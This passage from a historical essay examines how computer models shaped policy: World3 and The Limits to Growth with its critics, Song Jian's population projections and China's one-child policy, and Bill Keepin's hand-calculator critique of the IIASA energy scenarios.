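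Jay Forrester, a computer pioneer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had a method. He had helped to conceive SAGE, the computer system designed to guide American fighter aircraft towards Soviet bombers, and had then applied ideas from control engineering to factories and cities. In June 1970 he attended a Club meeting in Switzerland, and on the flight home he sketched a model of the world. When the Club's executives visited MIT three weeks later, he had a rough version running, and every run ended in collapse during the next century. The foundation now agreed to pay for an 18-month project. Forrester's former student Dennis Meadows led it, and his team developed the model into World3.

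Holme (2022) points out in *50 years of limits to growth* that most of the Club's conclusions predated its model and were already in Peccei's 1969 book, *The Chasm Ahead*, which used no simulations. Another Club member recalled that the runs ending in collapse impressed Peccei tremendously, and that he "obviously saw his fears confirmed" (quoted in Edwards). For the Club, then, the model was mainly a means of persuasion. The modellers seem to have been more curious, since they kept changing their assumptions to see whether the collapse would go away.

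### Stocks, flows and delays

Forrester's method, which he called system dynamics, describes the world as stocks and flows. A stock is a quantity that builds up or runs down, such as people, factories or ore in the ground, and a flow is whatever adds to it or drains it. At each time step, the computer adds the inflow to each stock and subtracts the outflow. World3 does this for population, farming, industry, nonrenewable resources and pollution, from 1900 to 2100.

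A feedback loop exists when a stock affects its own flows. Suppose, with invented figures, that the world has 100 units of industrial capital, meaning factories and machines. Each year companies invest 12% of that amount in new capital, and 5% of the old capital wears out. After one year there are 107 units, after two years 114.5, and after ten years almost 200. (World industrial output really was growing by about 7% a year in the 1960s.)

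Industry also uses up resources. As the best ores run out, companies have to put more of their capital into mining, which leaves less for investment. Growth stops if investment drops from 12% to 5% of capital, and at 3% capital shrinks by 2% a year. In World3, farms and hospitals depend on industry for things like fertiliser and equipment, so food and health care decline too, and the death rate rises.

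The model overshoots its limits instead of levelling off because of delays. A baby takes about fifteen years to reach the age of having children, and a pollutant may take twenty years to cause cancer. A population can keep growing for up to 70 years after its birth rate falls below replacement level. These delays do little harm when growth is slow, but when it is fast, stocks are already well past the limit by the time the warning arrives. Meadows and colleagues compare this to driving blindfolded on a passenger's instructions, which is safe only at low speed.

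### What happens when resources double

The "standard run" assumed that people would keep behaving as they had for the past century. It also assumed that the world had enough resources in 1970 to last 250 years at that year's rate of use. In the simulation, resources still ran short and industry collapsed around the middle of the 21st century.

The team then doubled the resources, and the model still collapsed, this time because of pollution. The extra resources had let industry grow for longer, so it produced more waste. The resources were also severely depleted, because exponential growth uses up even a doubled stock quickly. According to the book's formula, a stock that would last *s* years at today's rate of use will last ln(*rs* + 1)/*r* years if use grows at a rate *r*. If use grows by 4% a year, a 250-year supply lasts 60 years and a 500-year supply lasts 76.

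The team went on adding remedies, most of them starting in 1975.

| Assumptions | What ends growth |
|---|---|
| Standard run | Resource depletion |
| Resources doubled | Pollution |
| Resources doubled, and recycling cuts the new resources needed per unit of output to a quarter | Pollution |
| The same, with pollution per unit of output also cut to a quarter | Food shortage |
| The same, with farm yields also doubled | Pollution |
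| Resource and pollution measures with perfect birth control, but without the doubled yields | Food shortage, about 20 years later |
| All of these measures together | Soil erosion, resource depletion and pollution, before 2100 |

Holding the population constant did not help by itself either. *The Limits to Growth* reports that industrial capital kept growing in that run until resources ran out. The team concluded that the world could avoid collapse only by deliberately limiting the growth of both population and capital.

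The results in the table depend heavily on how the model represents the remedies. Each remedy is a one-time improvement, such as a halving or a quartering, while population and industry grow by a percentage every year. Exponential growth will eventually overtake any one-time improvement.

### Scenarios that read like predictions

The Limits to Growth team insisted that "none of these computer outputs is a prediction." They left the vertical scales off their graphs so that nobody would read exact values from them. They said they wanted to know the general pattern, just as anyone can say that a ball thrown upwards will come down without knowing exactly where. They also said the model was valid only up to the point where growth stops, which made the collapse, the most famous part of each graph, the least reliable by their own account. They explained that people would behave differently in a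 collapse and that they had not tried to model this.

But the same book says that without major change, growth "will certainly stop within the next century, at the latest". It also says that if present trends continue, the most probable result is a sudden and uncontrollable decline. These statements are conditional, so they are still scenarios in form. However, the team also argued that current policies were leading the world towards collapse and that those policies urgently needed to change. That argument makes sense only if the assumptions were likely to hold.

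Many readers took the runs as forecasts. The New York Times summed up the message as "Either civilization or growth must end, and soon." Keith Pavitt, one of the critics at the University of Sussex, warned that people tend to believe predictions and then gradually absorb the policy recommendations attached to them. His colleague William Page, however, read the runs as conditional warnings, so a careful reader could see the distinction.

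The computer clearly added to the book's authority. The Times reported that press agents described it as a "rediscovery of the laws of nature" by computer. Holme links the book's success to the high standing of science during the Apollo moon programme, when computer simulations of society were new. The team wrote that a computer could trace the consequences of their assumptions "without error". That is true of the arithmetic, but the assumptions could still be wrong.

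Before publication, the Club sent a draft to about forty people, most of them its own members, and presented the findings at meetings in Moscow and Rio de Janeiro. This provided little independent review. In a commentary it then added to the book, the Club admitted that the model left out critical social factors but still called for a significant change of direction within the decade. The full program came out in a separate technical volume in 1974, two years after the popular book.

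### The critics and the replies

Economists complained most about the data. William Nordhaus called his 1973 paper "World dynamics: measurements without data". Bardi points out that it was aimed directly at Forrester's book on his earlier world model, although the criticism extended to *The Limits to Growth*. In *Modelling innovation as toxic (techno-economic) positivity*, MacNeil (2025) quotes Nordhaus as saying that the main result was "a spurious and misleading precision", because nobody could be sure that an inaccurate model was better than ordinary judgement.

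The data were poor. Dennis Meadows later said that long series of figures for the whole world hardly existed, except for population. His main sources, the United Nations and the World Bank, were only about 25 years old. Forrester thought accurate data mattered less than the right structure, and that leaving out an important relationship was worse than including it inaccurately. To estimate how pollution shortens lives, for example, the team drew several plausible curves and tried each in the model. The general pattern of the results hardly changed, so they chose a curve on which a tenfold increase in pollution would have almost no effect on life expectancy and a hundredfold increase would have a large one.

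This was a form of sensitivity analysis, and it is a reasonable way to deal with one unknown. It is less convincing for a model with hundreds of unknowns, because several small errors may matter together even if none matters alone. MacNeil cites a 1976 study that found the model very sensitive to small changes in its numbers.

Thirteen researchers at Sussex's Science Policy Research Unit published the most detailed critique in 1973. It appeared outside Britain as *Models of Doom*. Dennis Meadows and Donella Meadows, the lead author on *The Limits to Growth*, had visited them in July 1972 and given them the technical reports. The Sussex team found that if technology improved continuously in every part of the model, the catastrophes were postponed indefinitely. In a reply printed in the same book, the MIT team said it was unsurprising that exponential growth could continue if one assumed "exponential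 technologies". They also accused their critics of attacking "the straw man of perfection", arguing that decisions could not wait for a perfect model.

Both sides had a point about technology. Whether the model collapses depends largely on whether technology improves as fast as industry grows, and each team had built its own assumption about this into the equations. Running the model could show what followed from each assumption, but not which one was right. The reply about perfection is weaker, because Nordhaus was asking only for some evidence that this model was better than none.

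Robert Solow, an economist at MIT, objected that the model had no built-in mechanism to reduce the use of a resource nearing exhaustion, as Angry Bear's *Is the Ecological Salvation of the Human Species at Hand?* (2018) recounts. In a market, scarcity raises the price, and buyers then use less or switch to something else. The MIT team had studied this effect in a separate model of single metals. In that model, the world's chromium lasted 125 years with rising prices and substitution, compared with 95 if use kept growing. Doubling the reserves added only another 20 years.

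In the chromium model, users also moved to other metals, so running out of chromium did not bring down the economy. This weakens the support the model seems to give the MIT team. Wilfred Beckerman, a British economist, made the same point about substitution for resources in general. World3 combines all nonrenewable resources, from oil to building stone, into one. The team later said it had allowed for some substitution, but a model with a single resource cannot show people switching from a scarce material to a plentiful one.

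Still, market prices were a less reliable guide to future scarcity than the optimists suggested. The New York Review of Books noted that copper rose from about $2,000 a ton in December 1973 to over $3,000 in April 1974, then fell to about $1,500 by the end of the year. A mining company could hardly tell from these prices how scarce copper would be in 1985. The same review was equally sceptical of the Club's claim that the food and oil crises of those years had vindicated it. It argued that the crises had almost nothing to do with the limits in the book, since political decisions had caused the oil shortage.

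Solow worried mainly about how people would use the models. The Old Canard (2015) quotes him as calling them "bad science and therefore bad guides to public policy". He had reason to worry, because in the 1970s Forrester told a congressional committee to slow population growth by curtailing investment in industry and food production. If Congress had followed this advice and the model was wrong, people might have gone hungry needlessly.

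But bad forecasts about growth do not show that growth is harmless. Nordhaus (1992) returned to the debate two decades later and wrote that it would be reckless to dismiss newer ecological concerns just because earlier alarms had been false.

### Inside the equations

Forty years after the book came out, the science writer Brian Hayes translated the whole program line by line into a modern computer language. In *Computation and the Human Predicament* (2012), he counts about 150 equations. Only 12 calculate stocks, such as population, and 21 calculate flows, such as births and deaths. These are the most trustworthy because they are bookkeeping. A population, for instance, can change only through these flows. The rest are "auxiliary" equations, which carry information from one part of the model to another and can take almost any form. The model also contains more than 400 constants and other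 numbers that someone had to choose.

Life expectancy in World3, for example, depends on food, health services, pollution and crowding, and the modellers had to decide how to combine these effects. They chose to multiply them, so losing all health services would reduce life expectancy to zero if the program did not keep it between 20 and 80 years. If they had added the effects, losing all health services would only have removed the benefit of health care. Without claiming that either rule is correct, Hayes points out that the model contains many choices of this kind, which readers of the popular book could not see.

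Hayes concludes that World3 is "more a polemical tool than a scientific instrument", although he agrees with the book that exponential growth cannot last. He compares it unfavourably with climate models, whose builders rely on well-understood physics and decades of careful measurements. The comparison is a little unfair to a dozen people working for a year or two on a question that includes human behaviour, but it is a good reason not to give World3 the authority of a climate model.

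### What the modellers concluded

Other groups soon built their own world models, some to refute the first. The Club of Rome's second report, from 1974, divided the world into ten regions. The Bariloche Foundation in Argentina thought *The Limits to Growth* had ignored inequality between rich and poor countries, and built its own model. By the early 1980s there were seven world models.

The world modellers compared their work at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), a research institute in Austria that was also developing energy models. *Groping in the Dark* (Meadows, Richardson and Bruckmann, 1982) reports that they agreed that population and physical capital cannot grow forever on a finite planet. They also agreed that continuing with current policies would not lead to a desirable future, and that technical changes alone would not be enough to produce one. But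 they knew of no physical or technical reason why the world could not meet everyone's basic needs for the foreseeable future, and they blamed social and political arrangements for the failure to do so.

This last conclusion shifts the emphasis considerably from 1972. The modellers had also become franker about their methods. They agreed that nobody should expect precise predictions from models of society, and that their models were weakest at representing social and political forces, which matter most in shaping the future. They could not agree on how to test a model, how far ahead they could see with it, or what to do when crucial data were missing.

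The rivals' agreement is impressive, but it covers only very general points. Nobody needs a computer to show that physical growth cannot continue forever on a finite planet. The models were supposed to predict when and how growth would end, and *Groping in the Dark* offers no common answer to that question.

### Does World3 fit the data?

Several researchers have since compared World3's projections with what happened. Hayes mentions a study by Graham Turner that found a close match for 1970 to 2000. Herrington (2022), in *The Limits to Growth model*, compared newer data with four scenarios: "business as usual", a second version of it with more resources, one with very rapid technological progress, and a "stabilised world". The data came closest to the scenarios with more resources and with rapid technological progress. Growth soon stops in both, but only the one with more resources ends in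 collapse.

A fit like this shows that the model's account of growth was not absurd, but not that a collapse is coming, because the scenarios look much alike while growth continues and diverge mainly afterwards. An essay from Resilience argues that the world closely resembles the standard run. But until growth stops for the reasons in the model, the same history could also fit a scenario without a collapse.

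The version of the model also matters. Herrington used one that the original team had recalibrated in 1992 and extended in 2004. Matching data that a model was adjusted to fit is not a successful forecast, so only the later years are a real test. Backtesting would be more informative if it also compared World3 with a much simpler model, such as one that extends each trend on its own, to see whether the feedback loops improve the result.

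Some of the book's statements were precise enough to check. It forecast about 7 billion people by 2000, unless death rates rose sharply. MacNeil gives the population in 2002 as about 6.3 billion and says it reached 7 billion around 2010. Page, at Sussex, had suspected that the MIT figure was too low, so his estimate was further off than the book's. Holme considers the book a failure as a forecast because it warned about famine and toxic pollution rather than global warming. It did report that carbon dioxide in the air was rising exponentially, but expressed the hope that nuclear power would end the rise before it affected the climate.

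### Why it settled no policy

Edwards finds that *The Limits to Growth* had few, if any, direct effects on policy. The Club of Rome did have access to powerful people. Presidents and prime ministers attended some of its meetings, and Valéry Giscard d'Estaing convened an international meeting on growth when he was France's finance minister. The book did influence how policy makers thought about the environment, and some later models used in climate policy descend from Forrester's work. The most important exception to the lack of direct effects may be China, where the missile scientist Song Jian applied similar methods to population.

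One explanation is that open publication and rival models worked as a check on World3. The Sussex team critiqued the model in detail within about a year, helped by the MIT team's willingness to share its technical reports. Edwards writes that within a couple of years most scientists regarded the world models with indifference or even contempt. The Club softened its position, and its executives conceded that "the real limits to growth are social, political and managerial". By the mid-1970s, Resources' *Limits to the Growth Debate* dismissed the idea of global physical limits within any period relevant to policy.

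But the lack of a powerful user probably mattered more. King and Kraemer had found that American agencies adopted models when they needed numbers to win an argument. Few ministries could have won an argument with a model that implied growth should stop. World3 also had no countries in it, so a finance minister could not use it to predict the effect of a tax or a dam. The Club admitted that the conclusions did not apply in detail to any particular country, and the MIT team said it could offer very little on practical steps.

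Vietnam also suggests that criticism alone would not have stopped a government determined to act on World3. The CIA had a rival estimate of enemy strength, but the military command published its own lower figure anyway because it needed one. No government needed World3 in that way or was determined to act on it, though the critics may have discouraged some who would otherwise have tried to use it.

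## Population projections and China's one-child policy

China limited most couples to one child from 1980 until 2015. Ethnic minorities were exempt at first, and from 1984 most rural couples could have a second child if their first was a girl. Many accounts trace the policy to *The Limits to Growth*, through population projections that the missile scientist Song Jian made at the end of the 1970s. If these accounts are right, a computer calculation helped decide how many children hundreds of millions of people could have.

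### A missile scientist and an imaginary island

Song had trained in the Soviet Union in cybernetics, the study of how to control machines and other systems, and worked at a missile laboratory in China's defence ministry. His background was unusual for a demographer, but China had few demographers. The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh, quoted in UCI School of Social Sciences' *Of Population Projections and Projectiles* (2010), describes sociology and demography as "essentially demolished under Mao", while most defence scientists could go on working. Qian Xuesen, Mao Zedong's trusted science adviser, also backed Song.

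Waning's *How the Chinese one-child policy sprouted by chance at the UT* traces Song's introduction to European work on population control to 1975, three years before the control theory congress in Helsinki where he is usually said to have discovered it. That spring a Chinese delegation arrived unannounced at a Dutch technical university in Twente, and a young mathematician, Geert Jan Olsder, had to entertain Song for the day. When they ran out of conversation, Olsder took him for a beer and described his group's research on population. The group imagined an island with no migration and, say, too many old people, and asked how to correct its age structure. Olsder met Song again in Helsinki, but he didn't realise that Song had used his work until 2008, when a journalist called him about Greenhalgh's book on the one-child policy.

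According to Freakonomics' *The Academic Origins of China's One Child Policy*, Olsder's paper was about how to "steer" a population from one age profile to another as quickly as possible by choosing the birth rate. This is much like guiding a missile. But somebody has to choose the target age profile, because it can't be derived from the mathematics.

### Carrying a population forward

A population projection starts with the number of people of each age. For each following year, the computer makes everyone a year older, removes the people expected to die and adds the expected births. It calculates births by multiplying the number of women of each age by the birth rate at that age. The total fertility rate is the sum of these birth rates, and it equals the number of children an average woman would have in her life if the rates stayed the same. Whoever runs the projection has to assume what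 this rate will be in future years.

As a simplified example with invented figures, suppose a country of 1 billion people has 550 million under 25, 300 million aged 25 to 49, and 150 million aged 50 to 74. Half of each group is female, and everyone dies at 75. Every 25 years, each group moves up one place, and the size of the new youngest group is that of the new middle group times half the fertility rate. With three births per woman, the 550 million young people have 825 million children, who in turn have about 1.24 billion. After *n* 25-year steps at a fertility rate *F*, the youngest group is 550 million × (*F*/2)ⁿ.

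| Births per woman | After 25 years | After 50 years | After 75 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 billion | 1.0 billion | 0.5 billion | 0.2 billion |
| 2 | 1.4 billion | 1.7 billion | 1.7 billion | 1.7 billion |
| 2.75 | 1.6 billion | 2.3 billion | 3.2 billion | 4.4 billion |
| 3 | 1.7 billion | 2.6 billion | 3.9 billion | 5.9 billion |
| 3.6 | 1.8 billion | 3.3 billion | 6.0 billion | 10.8 billion |

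Even with two births per woman, the population grows by about two-thirds before it levels off, because so many people are young at the start. China did have a young population in 1980, so its leaders had some reason to worry. But the table also shows that differences in the assumed fertility rate compound over time. Raising the rate by a fifth, from 3 to 3.6 births per woman, makes little difference after 25 years but nearly doubles the population after 100.

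*Is Demography Just a Numerical Exercise?* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2018) explains that Song's group projected a population of 4.3 billion by assuming three births per woman from 1980 to 2080. The rate of three came from a 1975 survey. Better data later put the 1975 rate at about 3.6, and Song and a co-author responded in a footnote that the difference had "no effect for population projection". This is true only in the sense that a scenario can assume any future rate. But if the rate did not need to match the data, the projection did not show where China's population was heading.

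By 1980 the assumed rate of three births per woman was also higher than the actual rate. Whyte, Wang and Cai (2015) report in *Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy* that fertility fell from close to six births per woman around 1970 to 2.7 or 2.8 by the end of the decade. Song's scenario had the rate rise slightly and then stay constant for a century, just after it had halved in ten years. In the simplified example, starting from 2.75 instead of 3 reduces the final population by a quarter.

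Small changes in assumptions can also make a large difference to careful forecasts. Wang and colleagues point out that the United Nations cut its projection of China's 2050 population by 120 million between its 2008 and 2010 editions, mainly because it assumed lower fertility. But the UN acknowledges that its projections are uncertain and keeps revising them.

Song's group also worked backwards from a target. It claimed that the ideal population in about 2080 for China, which already had about a billion people, was 700 million or less, and that only a fertility rate close to one child per woman would achieve this. A projection can show which birth rates would lead to 700 million people, but not whether that population is desirable.

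None of this required a world model like World3. The Seneca Effect's *Pixie Dust and Overpopulation* (2022) says there is no evidence that Song built one. The diagram that Greenhalgh reproduces from a 1981 paper by Song only extends population trends at different birth rates, which can be done with pencil and paper. The post also casts doubt on the Helsinki story, because Song's name is missing from the proceedings and none of the 294 papers was devoted to population growth.

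The blog thanks two *Limits to Growth* authors for their help, so it is not a neutral party, and Olsder's memory of meeting Song suggests that Song was in Helsinki after all. But the blog is right about the calculation, which did not include industry, resources or pollution. Still, the Club of Rome inspired Olsder's research, and Whyte, Wang and Cai say that the Club's book influenced Song's group. Song seems to have borrowed the Club's fear of overpopulation and combined it with a much simpler model.

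### The prestige of defence science

The best-known explanation of how this model became important is Greenhalgh's (2005). *Missile Science, Population Science* argues that between 1978 and 1980 Song used the resources and self-confidence of defence science to adapt the Club's ideas to China. He redefined the country's population problem, proposed one child for virtually all couples as the solution, and persuaded the leaders that it was the only way out. In her view, this broke a political deadlock and allowed them to adopt a strong policy. Marketplace (2010), citing her book *Just One Child*, adds that top leaders trusted the defence establishment Song belonged to, and that he "wowed" people at key meetings with computer projections.

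Her argument fits what happened at a conference in Chengdu in December 1979. *The Experiment of Eight Million People* (Riley, 2017) describes three proposals made there. Liu Zheng wanted the government to prohibit third births and strongly encourage couples to stop at one. Liang Zhongtang, the head of a provincial party school, wanted a stricter version of the existing policy, which promoted late marriage, long gaps between births and small families. Song wanted every couple to have only one child.

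Liang warned of a "4-2-1 problem", in which a couple would have to support four parents as well as their only child. But he came from an outlying province and made his projections by hand, while Song was a celebrated scientist with access to some of China's first computer models. Song's graphs helped senior officials build a consensus for the one-child limit.

Liang had no computer, but he may still have been right. The official target was to keep the population under 1.2 billion in 2000. *The True History of China's Disastrous One-Child Policy* (Whyte, 2015) cites a study by Western demographers, published soon after the policy began, which found that China could have met this target with a two-child limit and a minimum marriage age of 25. Song's projection of 4.3 billion had little bearing on that option because it assumed that women would go on having three children, which nobody at Chengdu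 was proposing.

### Cause or justification?

The dates below come from Riley, Waning, and Whyte, Wang and Cai.

| Date | Policy | Song's work |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1970s | "Later, longer, fewer" campaign sets limits of two children in cities and three in the countryside | |
| 1975 | | Olsder tells Song about his population research |
| 1977 | All couples told to stop at two | |
| 1978 | Leaders begin to consider a one-child limit; official slogan becomes "one is best, two at most" | Song meets Olsder again in Helsinki |
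| Spring 1979 | Chen Muhua, in charge of family planning, and Li Xiannian, a party vice-chairman, speak in favour of one child | Group produces its projections from 1979 |
| December 1979 | Chengdu conference | Song argues for one child for all |
| September 1980 | Open letter from the party's Central Committee announces the policy | |

Whyte, Wang and Cai dispute several common beliefs about the one-child policy. They argue that coercion began before 1980, since officials in the 1970s already tracked women's menstrual cycles and pressed those with unauthorised pregnancies to have abortions. At least 70% of the fall in fertility between 1970 and the 2010s came before the policy, so they conclude that runaway population growth did not force China's leaders to adopt it. In their account, the leaders wanted faster growth in income per head and had begun to consider a one-child limit before Song's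 group produced its projections, which gave them a "ready and purportedly scientific rationale".

One claim is that the projections caused the policy, and that China would have chosen something milder without them. A separate claim is that leaders used the projections to justify a policy they already wanted.

There is strong evidence that politicians used Song's projections to justify the one-child policy. Wang and colleagues write that politicians treated them as "scientific proof". The open letter also relied on an alarming figure. According to the political scientist Tyrene White (2016), in *China's Population Policy in Historical Context*, it warned that the population could reach 1.5 billion by the end of the century if the government did nothing, although the government had already been doing a great deal to limit population growth for ten years.

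Showing that the projections caused the policy is much harder. They can't have given the leaders the idea, which was already official by 1978. They may have affected how strict the policy became, since "one is best, two at most" is much less strict than one child for nearly everyone. The leaders did not all agree. Riley reports that Zhao Ziyang and Hu Yaobang, who were about to become premier and party secretary-general, took an interest in Liang's proposal. White takes a view close to Greenhalgh's, that the scientists persuaded Deng Xiaoping, the country's leader, even though their models were based on faulty and inadequate data.

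Yi Fuxian, a scientist in the United States who campaigned against the policy, gives an account between the two. In *The end of China's one-child policy, 10 years later* (Free Malaysia Today, 2026), he writes that Chen Muhua proposed the limit in 1979 with Deng's support, but that the leaders did not decide to implement it until 1980, after Song and the economist Tian Xueyuan had warned of a population of 4.26 billion.

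But the order of events does not prove that the warning changed anyone's mind. Liang's projections supported a milder policy, which the leaders rejected. In 1984 they relaxed the rules for rural families after widespread resistance and reports of female infanticide, although Song's arithmetic had not changed. Both decisions suggest that politics mattered more than the projections. Olsder thinks China would have adopted the policy without his work, though he has a reason to hope so, since it would make him less responsible.

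The leaders were most likely going to tighten the limits anyway, and Song's graphs probably helped those who wanted the strictest version to defeat the doubters. Whyte, Wang and Cai caution that the record of how the leaders reached their decision is still unclear, so Greenhalgh could still be right about the last step in that decision.

### Who has answered for it

In 1983, the campaign's worst year, China carried out 14.4 million abortions and 20.7 million sterilisations, many of them forced. By the end of that year Qian Xinzhong, the head of the family planning commission, had lost his post after critics called the campaign too drastic. His successor, Wang Wei, lost the post when the birth rate rose, although many experts blamed the large number of people reaching childbearing age. Neither man had to answer for the decision to impose the one-child limit. In 1982 the party had made birth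 planning a "basic national policy", and Riley explains that this status put its fundamentals beyond criticism.

Liang was able to test his idea in Yicheng county, Shanxi, which from 1985 allowed couples to have two children if they married late and spaced their births. Three other areas had similar rules. Riley finds that these experiments were popular and had good demographic and social results. Yet the government did not adopt a two-child limit nationally until 2015.

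Inaccurate birth statistics helped the one-child policy survive. From 1991, local officials who missed their birth targets could not be promoted, so many of them under-reported births, much as officers in Vietnam had improved the ratings of their own areas. The under-reporting made it easier for the family planning commission to argue that true fertility was higher than reported. Yi reports that the 2000 census found 1.22 births per woman and that officials revised this to 1.8. In 2007 the commission's spokesman pointed out that a rate of 1.2 would make family planning policies unnecessary.

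The commission also used a projection to defend its record. In 2006 its minister announced that birth control had prevented 400 million births. Wang and colleagues traced the figure to a study that the commission's predecessor had sponsored. The study fitted a straight line to China's birth rates from 1950 to 1970, extended it to 1998, and calculated that there had been 338 million fewer births than the line predicted. Officials later raised the total to 400 million and moved the starting date from 1970 to 1980, so that the one-child policy got all the credit.

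Whyte, Wang and Cai compared the study's projection of China's birth rate with what happened in 16 countries that had similar birth rates in 1970 and no compulsory birth control. The average rate in those countries fell to about 22 births per thousand people by 1998, while the study had assumed that China's would still be above 28. The demographer Daniel Goodkind has since defended the estimate of 400 million averted births, but Wang and colleagues found that the calculation works only if fertility would have jumped from 2.8 to 4.6 births per woman in a single year without the policy.

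Yi is especially critical of Peng Peiyun, who ran the family planning commission from 1988 to 1998. Peng praised a brutal local campaign of forced abortions and died in December 2025 without being held accountable. Riley describes her more favorably, as something of a dissenter who tried and failed to loosen the rules in the 1980s.

Scholars share some of the blame. Feng, Gu and Cai (2016), in *The End of China's One-Child Policy*, say the policy ended at least a decade too late and that parts of the academic community had "informed and misinformed" policy makers. Song later joined the party's Central Committee and headed the Chinese Academy of Engineering, and he was still intervening to protect the one-child limit in 2007. Yi (2023), in the Taipei Times, estimates that China's population would have peaked at about 1.6 billion without any restrictions. But *Song Jian* (2011), in the state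 newspaper China Daily, lists helping to formulate the one-child policy among Song's achievements.

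## The IIASA energy study and its untested computer models

China's leaders treated Song Jian's population projections as advanced science, although anyone could have made them with pencil and paper. The IIASA energy study, the most ambitious study of the world's energy system up to that time, used much more elaborate computer models, but some of its main results could also be reproduced simply. Bill Keepin (1983) did so with a hand calculator in *A Critical Appraisal of the IIASA Energy Scenarios*.

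The study came from IIASA, an institute in Austria where scientists from both sides of the Cold War worked together and where the world modellers also compared their work. Over seven years in the 1970s, the study examined how the world could meet its energy needs until 2030. Wolf Häfele led it, with more than 140 scientists from 20 countries taking part, and it cost at least $6.5 million. The results were published in 1981 as *Energy in a Finite World*. McDonald's executive summary, published under the same title that year, was written for a wider readership. Most of the money came from the institute's national member organisations. Other funders included the United Nations Environment Programme, the West German research ministry, the Austrian National Bank and the Volkswagen Foundation, which had earlier paid for the work behind *The Limits to Growth*.

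### Three models in a loop

The team divided the world into seven regions and wrote two main scenarios for each, one with high economic growth and one with low. *The IIASA Set of Energy Models* (Basile, 1980) describes the three main models that calculated energy figures from that growth.

1. MEDEE-2 calculated how much energy each region would need. The analysts gave it assumptions about the population, the economy and daily life, such as how far people would travel.
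2. MESSAGE looked for the cheapest way to supply that energy over 50 years. It used linear programming, a method of finding the lowest-cost combination that stays within given limits. The limits covered the available coal, oil, gas and uranium, and how fast a region could build new power stations.
3. IMPACT calculated how much investment, land, water and labour this supply would take.

In the published diagram, the models formed a loop. If IMPACT showed that energy would absorb too much investment, the team could lower its assumption about economic growth, recalculate demand and repeat the process until the results were consistent. People did most of this feedback by hand. Basile calls a scenario "not a forecast", and argues that formal models make assumptions explicit and so can serve as "a defense against bias in decision making".

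Häfele presented the study's "robust" conclusions in articles and many speeches. The world would burn unprecedented amounts of dirty fossil fuels such as tar sands and oil shale, and coal use might grow fivefold. Nuclear power would supply about 23% of the world's energy by 2030, whether growth was high or low. In the longer run, the world would have to move to large solar plants, liquid fuels made from coal, and fast breeder reactors, which produce more nuclear fuel than they use, and construction had to start at once. Keepin calculated that the nuclear figures would require finishing a large power station every four to six days for 50 years.

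### Oil supply on a hand calculator

Keepin came to IIASA in 1981 to study the energy models, but stopped that work when he noticed things that troubled him. Instead, he ignored the models' equations, combined the team's input numbers in the most obvious way, and compared the result with the models' output.

One of his examples is oil production in a region made up of Western Europe, Japan, Australia, New Zealand, Israel and South Africa. Quantities are in gigawatt-years (GWyr). One GWyr is the energy a large power station produces by running nonstop for a year. According to the team's inputs, the region had 17,480 GWyr of cheap oil, 3,300 GWyr of more expensive oil, and plenty of a third kind that was even more expensive. The inputs also limited how much oil the region could extract each year. Keepin assumed that it would always extract the maximum and use the cheapest oil first. The figures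 below are for the high-growth scenario, and each row covers five years.

| Period | Yearly limit (GWyr) | Total extracted so far (GWyr) |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 485 | 2,425 |
| 1985 | 515 | 5,000 |
| 1990 | 490 | 7,450 |
| 1995 | 455 | 9,725 |
| 2000 | 405 | 11,750 |
| 2005 | 365 | 13,575 |
| 2010 | 340 | 15,275 |
| 2015 | 320 | 16,875 |
| 2020 | 260 | 18,175 |
| 2025 | 295 | 19,650 |
| 2030 | 305 | 21,175 |

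The cheap oil runs out in the 2020 period, when the total passes 17,480. In that period the region extracts about 120 GWyr a year of cheap oil and 140 of the second kind, which runs out in the 2030 period. This calculation ignores prices, demand and every other fuel, yet its results are almost identical to the models' published results for oil.

The same region had 92,900 GWyr of its cheapest coal, about twice the 45,875 GWyr that the yearly production limits allowed over the whole period, so it never ran short. The models' figures for coal production therefore repeated the limits that the team had typed in.

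Keepin ranked the electricity technologies by cost, with hydroelectric power first, followed by ordinary nuclear reactors, breeders and coal. He let each one grow as fast as its limit allowed until the total met demand. His results matched the models' results up to 2010 in the high scenario and for 35 years in the low one. The limit on a new technology came from a one-line formula, in which the capacity added in each period was a constant multiple of the capacity added in the previous period, plus another constant. The rapid growth of breeder reactors in the scenarios therefore came from the two constants and a starting date, all of which the team had chosen.

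The loop did little to correct such choices. The link from IMPACT back to economic growth existed only "in theory", as the full technical report acknowledged in one place. The other two models exchanged results, but this mostly led to small adjustments, such as a 12% cut in one region's electricity use by 2030. The costs and limits that determined the energy supply were not part of the loop. The team could also have used MESSAGE to limit pollution in its scenarios, but it left that part of the model switched off, even though the scenarios contained a huge increase in coal.

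### A two per cent advantage

A model that simply reproduces its inputs can still be useful if the inputs are reliable, or if the results barely change when the inputs do. The team could not claim that its inputs were reliable, because it had assumed that most costs would stay the same for half a century. By 1982, the real costs of generating electricity from coal and from nuclear power were already more than double its figures.

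Keepin therefore tested how much the costs mattered. In the region that included Western Europe, electricity initially cost $136 per kilowatt-year from an ordinary reactor and $143 from a breeder. In the model, cheap uranium ran out in 2005, which raised the cost of electricity from an ordinary reactor to $146. Breeder electricity was now $3, or about 2%, cheaper, so MESSAGE added breeders at the maximum rate it allowed and phased out ordinary reactors. If breeder electricity had cost 2.5% more, it would have lost this advantage.

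The date of the switch to breeder reactors depended on how much uranium the team classed as cheap, and nobody knew the true amount. For Latin America, the team classed only 1.6% of the uranium as cheap. Keepin calculated that if the share had been 8.7%, the low scenario for the region would have had no breeders by 2030.

His most dramatic example came from the low scenario for the United States and Canada. He raised the cost of nuclear power by 16% and the limit on coal extraction by what he described as 7%. Nuclear power's share of electricity in 2030 fell from 77% to zero, and coal's rose from 8% to 85%.

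The team's published sensitivity tests did not reveal this problem. In one test, the team doubled the cost of every way of generating electricity and found that demand fell by only 8%. Doubling all the costs leaves their order unchanged, and the order decided which power stations the model built. Some people at the institute had known about the danger. A 1975 IIASA report on an early version of the model found that a technology's share of energy supply could range from nothing to over 70% as costs varied. The later publications did not cite it. Keepin concluded that the energy supply projections were "opinion, rather than credible scientific analysis".

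### Why nobody noticed

*Models, Muddles and Megapolicies* (Wynne, 1983) tries to explain how this could happen at a respected institute. It opens with a quotation from Weizenbaum about computer systems that have no authors. Brian Wynne was working at IIASA on how institutions shape policy. At first Keepin's findings did not interest him much, because it was already well known that some energy models did little. He became interested when he heard that colleagues were treating Keepin as a bright but naive young man who had discovered what everyone in the field already knew. Wynne then looked up what the study's publications said about the models and what other experts believed, and found that both flatly contradicted his colleagues' claim.

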